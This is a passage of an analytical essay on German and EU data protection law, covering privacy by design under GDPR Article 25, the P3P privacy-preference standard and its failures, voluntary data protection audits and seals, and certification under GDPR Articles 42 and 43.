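Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR uses the term "data minimisation" for the rule that personal data must be adequate, relevant and no more than the purpose requires. In German terminology, this is mostly the necessity rule. It does not expressly cover whether the controller could have chosen another system. The GDPR therefore adopted less of Section 3a than the term suggests.

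Article 25 comes closer, and Petrlic (2018) described it as firmly anchoring privacy by design in the regulation. Its first paragraph requires the controller to take suitable technical and organizational measures, such as pseudonymization, to put the data protection principles into effect. The duty begins when the controller decides on the means of processing, before there are any data, and continues during the processing. How much the controller has to do depends on the state of the art, the cost, the kind of processing and the risks to people. Under the second paragraph, a system's default settings must limit processing to the data necessary for each specific purpose. A new social media profile, for instance, must not be public by default.

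Both paragraphs are binding, but only on the controller, and supervisory authorities can impose fines for breaches. Raschke pointed out that the law can reach software makers only indirectly, although they are the ones who would have to build in the protective defaults. The controller must demand a suitable product, and the maker may then decide whether to supply it.

According to Recital 78, part of the GDPR's explanatory introduction, makers should be encouraged to consider data protection when they develop products, and public tenders should take design and default settings into account. Recitals help courts interpret the articles but create no duties of their own, so the experts' proposals on makers and procurement appear in the GDPR only as recommendations.

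This is partly because the regulation's duties apply to those who process personal data or have others process it. A company that sells a program and never sees its customers' data does neither. To impose duties on such a company, the EU would have had to add product law to a regulation about processing. The European Data Protection Board (EDSA in German), made up of the supervisory authorities, could only call on makers to use protective design as a competitive advantage.

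The gap does not matter for companies that write and run their own software. In December 2024 the Irish supervisory authority fined Meta 251 million euros, including 240 million for breaches of Article 25, over a flaw in Facebook that had exposed about 29 million accounts. A firm that had sold the same faulty code to someone else would not have been liable under that article.

### Roßnagel's criticism

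In 2019 Roßnagel and Geminn counted the duty to protect data through system design among the GDPR's improvements for consumers, but objected that the regulation makes too little use of it. In *Moving Data Protection Forward* (2024), they proposed 33 changes, including duties for manufacturers, penalties for violating those duties, and new versions of the provisions on design and default settings. By then Roßnagel was data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse and had to enforce the regulation himself.

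They argued that the GDPR is too abstract, and that controllers use the resulting uncertainty to consumers' disadvantage. They blamed an exaggerated idea of technological neutrality, under which the same provisions cover a local craftsman's customer list and the internet of things. They wanted special rules for particularly risky functions, such as tracking, facial recognition and profiling. They also suggested that an authority could check a system's data protection functions before the system goes on sale, as already happens with cars and medical devices.

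There is a reasonable case for technology-neutral rules, because a law that names particular techniques soon goes out of date, and companies can avoid it by using a slightly different one. Roßnagel and Geminn accepted this, so they wanted rules about functions rather than individual products. For example, a rule on facial recognition would still apply when the software improves.

Another possible reply is that authorities and courts can fill in the details. The European Data Protection Board has published guidelines on Article 25 with practical examples. Roßnagel and Geminn answered that such guidelines are not binding, and that a court ruling takes years and may be outdated by the time it appears. This is a good answer where one more sentence in the text could settle an open question. Their complaint about neutrality towards risk fits Article 25 less well, because the article expressly adjusts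 the duty to the risks. It does not require the same measures of a craftsman and the operator of a tracking network. Its weakness is instead that both have to work out for themselves what it requires, which is easier for the tracking network because it can afford better lawyers.

Imposing duties on manufacturers would matter more than improving the wording of Article 25, because better wording would do little for a dentist whose software cannot delete records.

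### Did the GDPR take these ideas from the report?

Article 25 clearly resembles the report, but the ideas had several other sources. In 1995, six years before the report, the data protection authorities of the Netherlands and the Canadian province of Ontario published a joint study on privacy-enhancing technologies. They examined how much identifying information a system needs and proposed a component that separates a user's identity from the rest of the data. Ann Cavoukian, Ontario's privacy commissioner from 1997 to 2014, later made "privacy by design" known internationally, and an international conference of data protection commissioners endorsed the concept in October 2010.

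The European Commission used the term "privacy by design" in its November 2010 concept for revising the 1995 directive. Roßnagel approved of this a few weeks later but complained that the concept contained no requirements for manufacturers. The term also entered EU legislation before the GDPR. Hansen (2017), in *Technischer Datenschutz*, cited a 2014 regulation on electronic identification that requires the framework connecting national systems to promote privacy by design. The *Preliminary Opinion on privacy by design* (2018), issued by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, traces the principle from early technical research to the GDPR.

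The wording of the GDPR also draws on the 1995 directive. Recital 46 of the directive called for technical measures both when a system is designed and during processing, though mainly for security, and Article 25 of the GDPR names the same two points in time. Article 5(1)(c) continues the directive's rule that data must be adequate, relevant and not excessive. An expert statement on the draft GDPR, published by the Deutscher Bundestag, expressed disappointment that the regulation as a whole carried on the directive's concepts instead of modernizing them.

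The report's influence is easier to document in Germany than in the EU. A July 2011 draft for a parliamentary inquiry into the internet (Deutscher Bundestag, 2011) cites it repeatedly. The key-points paper that the Konferenz der Datenschutzbeauftragten des Bundes und der Länder adopted in 2010 may have carried some of the report's ideas further. But German citations do not prove that the report influenced EU law, and there is no comparable evidence linking it to the text of the GDPR.

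A common origin explains the resemblance between the report and the GDPR at least as well as direct influence does. Pfitzmann was part of the international research on anonymous communication. His article with Roßnagel describes its methods, including servers that recode messages so that an observer cannot match incoming and outgoing ones, and refers readers to his own university's project. The report and the GDPR could both draw on that research without one borrowing from the other. The GDPR did not adopt the proposals that would point more clearly to the report, which were binding duties for makers and a binding preference in public procurement. These may have failed in the negotiations, so their absence does not rule out influence. On the available evidence, the report was an early and unusually complete statement of ideas that reached the GDPR mainly by other routes.

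## Self-data-protection, audits and certification

Besides duties for operators and manufacturers, Roßnagel, Pfitzmann and Garstka wanted people to be able to protect their own data and companies to benefit from protecting other people's.

### Protection by the user

Self-data-protection (*Selbstdatenschutz*) means technical tools that people use to protect their own data, such as encryption, pseudonyms and software that applies their preferences. In system data protection, the operator protects the data, for example when a mail provider programs its servers to delete delivery records. A customer who encrypts a message before sending it is using self-data-protection, which protects the content even if the provider is careless.

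Because national law has a limited reach online, Roßnagel and Pfitzmann wanted citizens to have the means to protect themselves.

Encryption keeps outsiders from reading a message, but the recipient can still read it. A bookshop needs an address to deliver to, and no program on the customer's computer can stop the shop from selling that address later. People who hand over data therefore need to know beforehand what the recipient will do with it. Roßnagel and Pfitzmann cited a web standard called the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) as an example of a tool for this.

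### How P3P worked

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published P3P in 2002. A visit to a website was supposed to go like this:

1. The website publishes its privacy policy in a format that software can read.
2. The user tells their own software once which practices they accept.
3. When the user visits the site, the software fetches the policy and compares it with these preferences.
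4. The software gives a green light or warns the user.
5. After a warning, the user accepts the conditions or leaves.

A user of P3P software might allow shops to use their address for delivery but not to share it with advertisers. The software would approve a bookshop whose policy listed only delivery and warn about one that also listed sharing. Roßnagel and Pfitzmann discussed P3P under transparency, separately from self-data-protection. This makes sense because the software only shows the user what the site has promised and cannot make the site keep the promise.

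The software was meant to replace reading privacy policies, a task that hardly anyone can manage. *Necessary But Not Sufficient*, by the computer scientist Lorrie Faith Cranor (2013), cites an estimate that reading every visited website's privacy policy once a year would take a person 244 hours, or 40 minutes a day.

Early supporters had hoped that browsers would negotiate with websites and that users would accept discounts in return for data. W3C left negotiation out of the final standard because it was complicated, industry showed little interest, and some doubted that consumers would benefit. Users could therefore only accept or reject a site's conditions.

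### What became of P3P

Microsoft built P3P into versions 6 to 9 of Internet Explorer, and Netscape supported it in version 7. Firefox, Safari and Chrome never supported it. W3C closed the working group in 2006 because too few companies took part, and the next version remained a draft.

In *P3P Deployment on Websites*, Cranor, Egelman and colleagues found P3P on 10% of sites in the top 20 results of typical searches, and on 21% for shopping searches. They saw adoption increase between 2003 and 2006 in a set of more than 5,000 sites, but Reay, Beatty and colleagues (2007), in *A Survey and Analysis of the P3P Protocol's Agents, Adoption, Maintenance*, compared surveys from 2003 and 2005 and called adoption stagnant. Either way, most of the sites a user was likely to visit had no P3P policy for the software to compare with the user's preferences.

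Many of the policies also contained errors. In an earlier study, Cranor found technical errors on about a third of the sites with P3P, though only 7% had errors serious enough to stop the software from evaluating the policy. More worryingly, Cranor and colleagues later found that most P3P policies differed from the same site's written policy. Some differences came from ambiguous wording, but others gave the two versions completely different meanings, so a user could get a green light for a practice that the written policy described quite differently.

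Internet Explorer relied mainly on a short version of the policy, a string of codes about cookies, the small files through which sites recognize a visitor. It used these codes to decide whether to accept, restrict or block a site's cookies. In *Token Attempt* (2010), Leon, Cranor and colleagues automatically checked the codes on 33,139 websites and found errors on 11,176, about a third. These included 21 of the 100 most visited sites and 134 sites certified by TRUSTe, a private privacy seal program, according to the World Privacy Forum's *Many Failures*.

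Some of these errors were probably careless, but sites also had a motive to publish codes that the browser would accept, whatever they did with the data. P3P relied on companies to disclose their own practices, and hardly anyone checked what they published. Encryption, by contrast, works even when a provider does not want to cooperate. Cranor concluded that standardized notices may be necessary, but will fail users unless paired with usable ways to choose and proper enforcement.

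### The burden on the individual

Even a tool that works requires effort from the user, who has to install it, set the preferences, respond to the warnings and perhaps give up a cheaper bookshop. People with little time or technical knowledge are the least likely to do this, though they may need protection most.

Two figures from a parliamentary hearing on 23 March 2009 suggest that the effect of a data protection rule depends heavily on who has to act. According to the transcript, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Öffentliche Anhörung von Sachverständigen* (2009), a representative of the magazine publishers said that at most 10 in 100,000 people who received advertising letters objected. The president of the mail-order association expected no more than 10 to 20% of customers to agree in writing to the use of their addresses for advertising. Both men were arguing against an opt-in rule, so they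 had reason to choose striking numbers, and they were talking about different groups of people. Still, almost everyone counts as willing when people have to object, but at most a fifth do when they have to consent. Most people apparently do nothing in either case, so protection that requires them to act will reach few of them.

Roßnagel and Pfitzmann argued that self-data-protection supplements legal duties. They also wanted rules on system design, transparency and the voluntariness of consent, which protect customers who never install anything. This argument holds where the law is effective, but they wanted self-data-protection precisely because the law was not effective everywhere. A German user's own tools may have been the only protection available against a foreign company that traded in online profiles in 2002, in which case the burden was entirely on the user.

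The GDPR has narrowed this gap. Under Article 3 it also applies to companies outside the EU that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behavior there. Authorities may still find it hard to collect fines abroad, but a lack of applicable law no longer forces users to rely on their own software.

### Preference signals after P3P

The GDPR has few provisions on software of this kind. Article 21(5) allows users of online services to object by automated means to the processing of their data, but it neither requires browsers to offer this function nor sets a technical standard for the signal.

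Germany tried a different approach with an ordinance on consent management services, in force since 1 April 2025. A recognized service stores a user's answers to cookie requests so that websites do not have to ask again on every visit. The federal data protection commissioner decides which services qualify. But websites are free to ignore these services, which was also the main weakness of P3P. A site that earns money from tracking has little reason to adopt a service that makes tracking easier to refuse.

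In November 2025 the European Commission proposed binding rules as part of its "Digital Omnibus", a package of changes to EU digital law. Websites would have to accept machine-readable signals by which users consent, refuse or object, and browser makers, except small and medium-sized firms, would have to let users send them. This would remove the two biggest obstacles to P3P, which were that websites and browser makers could both decline to take part. However, the proposal exempts media companies, and many news sites rely partly on targeted advertising.

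Automated signals also work better for refusing than for consenting. A user can sensibly refuse all advertising cookies in advance, but blanket consent to whatever websites may want is hardly informed, because the user does not yet know the company or the purpose. A browser setting can therefore handle many refusals for people, though not every decision that a consent-based legal system requires of them.

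### The market argument for audits

Roßnagel, Pfitzmann and Garstka wanted to use competition to get companies to protect data, because they thought commands, prohibitions and later inspections were not enough on their own. In a voluntary data protection audit, an outside expert would assess whether the way an organization managed data protection was suited to continuously improving it. An organization that passed could advertise with an audit mark.

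For this to work, the audit must show customers something they cannot see for themselves. The proposed mark would have done so only in part, because it covered how an organization managed data protection. A company with poor practices and a convincing plan to improve them might pass, but customers would probably take the mark to mean that their data were already safe. The quality of the assessor matters too, as the 134 faulty sites with a TRUSTe certificate suggest. The data protection authority of Schleswig-Holstein (ULD) argued in its *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf Datenschutzauditgesetz* (2008) that people trust a seal only if they trust the body that awards it and its procedure.

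Customers must then prefer companies with the mark. Roßnagel and Pfitzmann regarded the fear of misuse as a decisive obstacle to online trade, so they expected good data protection to attract business. This is plausible, but a person who fears misuse may avoid online shops instead of comparing their marks.

Finally, competitors have a reason to follow only if the additional business is worth more than the audit and the improvements cost. Roßnagel, Pfitzmann and Garstka may have doubted this themselves, because they added incentives that do not depend on private customers. Besides the preference for certified products in public procurement, they considered relaxing some legal requirements for organizations that passed an audit or used such products.

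The argument is stronger for certified products than for audited organizations. Buyers such as the dentist whose software cannot delete old records are themselves responsible for the breach, so they have a direct interest in a reliable certificate. ULD reported that some products that held more than half of their German market segment were impossible to use lawfully, for example because they kept no proper logs.

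The two kinds of assessment also need different procedures. ULD's *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf der Bundesregierung eines Gesetzes zur Regelung des Datenschutzaudits* (2009) explains that an organization can usually correct faults in its own procedures after an audit, whereas faults in a finished product are often hard to repair. Buyers must be able to rely on the product when they buy it. However, a certificate cannot guarantee lawful use, which also depends on the systems connected to the product and the people who operate it.

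### Schleswig-Holstein's audit and seal

Schleswig-Holstein had introduced both instruments in its own data protection act. ULD audited public bodies in the state and awarded a seal to products and services. Private experts examined the product for the seal, then ULD checked their work and published a short version of the report. The state's authorities had to give priority to certified products when they bought software.

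ULD carried out 23 audits between 2001 and October 2008. It reported that they had led to defects being corrected, some of them serious, especially in data security and data protection management. Federal authorities also asked for audits, but ULD had no legal power to audit them. Microsoft obtained certification for two products to improve its chances on the European market. ULD developed the seal into a European one called EuroPriSe from 2007 to 2009, with EU funding and partners from eight countries.

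ULD was describing its own service, so its favorable verdict should be treated with some caution. The audits do show that an outside assessment can find serious problems, even where a supervisory authority already exists. However, they provide almost no evidence about competition, because residents cannot simply switch to a town hall with a better audit. The product seal is a better test of competition. Microsoft evidently saw some commercial value in it, but the state's purchasing rule had also created part of the demand. The experience therefore supports combining certificates with public procurement, as the three experts had proposed, more than it supports relying on customers alone.

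### Section 9a and the bill of 2009

The federal data protection audit had a legal basis before the report was complete. Section 9a of the BDSG, part of the May 2001 amendment, allowed controllers and makers of data processing systems to have independent experts assess their data protection and to publish the result. But it left the requirements, the procedure and the approval of experts to a further statute, without which nobody could carry out a federal audit.

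The government later attributed the delay to the need to consult numerous institutions experienced in accreditation and certification. ULD, which called itself the only public body in Germany with extensive practical experience of such audits, said it was never consulted.

A scandal in summer 2008 over illegal trade in personal data finally led to a bill. The bill limited the audit mostly to private companies and left the checks to private inspection bodies. A committee was to write guidelines for data protection beyond the legal minimum, and companies had to follow them to earn the seal. Yet a company could keep its seal after moderately serious violations.

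Both opponents and supporters of an audit criticized the bill. The banking associations' *Stellungnahme des Zentralen Kreditausschusses zum Gesetzentwurf der Bundesregierung* (2009) called an audit act unnecessary. The associations feared that it would devalue companies' internal data protection officers and create "two-class" data protection, presumably because law-abiding companies without a seal would look second-rate. At the hearing in March 2009, the law professor Hans Peter Bull supported the idea of an audit but called the bill a failure that would burden companies more than it helped anyone. He thought a seal should simply show that a company takes the law seriously. Peter Gola, of a professional association for data protection, doubted that the committee could write guidelines specific enough to be useful.

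ULD objected that the bill provided too little control. It argued that an inspection body and the company that pays it both want a certificate with minimal effort and expense. An authority with no financial interest should therefore take part, at least for products. ULD also saw no market incentive in the draft of October 2008. A company that volunteered would pay fees, take on new duties to provide information and face new penalties, without the advantage in public procurement that Schleswig-Holstein offered.

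This last objection seems the most damaging, because the argument for a voluntary audit depends on companies wanting one. The bill was burdensome enough to deter businesses, yet it did not ensure the reliability that might have made the seal valuable to them.

On 1 July 2009 the Bundestag's interior committee removed the audit act from the bill but kept the changes to address trading. In its report, the committee attributed the removal to criticism from the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, and others. A three-year pilot project in one industry was to come first. Section 9a stayed in force without the statute it needed. The Free Democrats, who had themselves moved for an audit law, called this a blatant case of legislative failure. The next coalition planned a data protection foundation that would develop an audit, as Schaar noted in *Ein Datenschutzrecht für das 21. Jahrhundert*.

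### Certification under the GDPR

Articles 42 and 43 of the GDPR finally created a general legal framework for certification, which is voluntary, as the experts had wanted. Certificates last at most three years before renewal. A supervisory authority or an accredited certification body issues them, using criteria approved by an authority or the European Data Protection Board. Accredited bodies must show that they are independent and free of conflicts of interest. This meets part of ULD's objection to the German bill, although a private body may still depend on fees from the companies it assesses.

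A certificate under Article 42 of the GDPR shows that processing operations comply with the regulation. This is roughly the standard that Bull had preferred, rather than the extra requirements of the German bill or the continuous improvement that Roßnagel and Pfitzmann had in mind. It makes the certificate easier to understand. But like the duties in Article 25, certification does not extend to makers that only sell software, so the GDPR leaves out the product certificate, for which the market argument was strongest.

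The rewards for certification are also smaller than the experts had proposed. Authorities take certification into account when they decide on a fine, and a company can use it as evidence that it has met its duties, including those on privacy by design. Under Article 42, a certificate does not reduce the company's responsibility, which rules out the kind of legal relief that Roßnagel and Pfitzmann had considered. That is probably wise, because otherwise an assessor's mistake could lower the protection of everyone whose data the company holds. Without legal relief or a preference in public procurement, though, certification again depends mainly on whether customers and business partners ask for it. The European Data Protection Board did not approve the first criteria for a Europe-wide seal, Europrivacy, until October 2022, more than four years after the GDPR began to apply.
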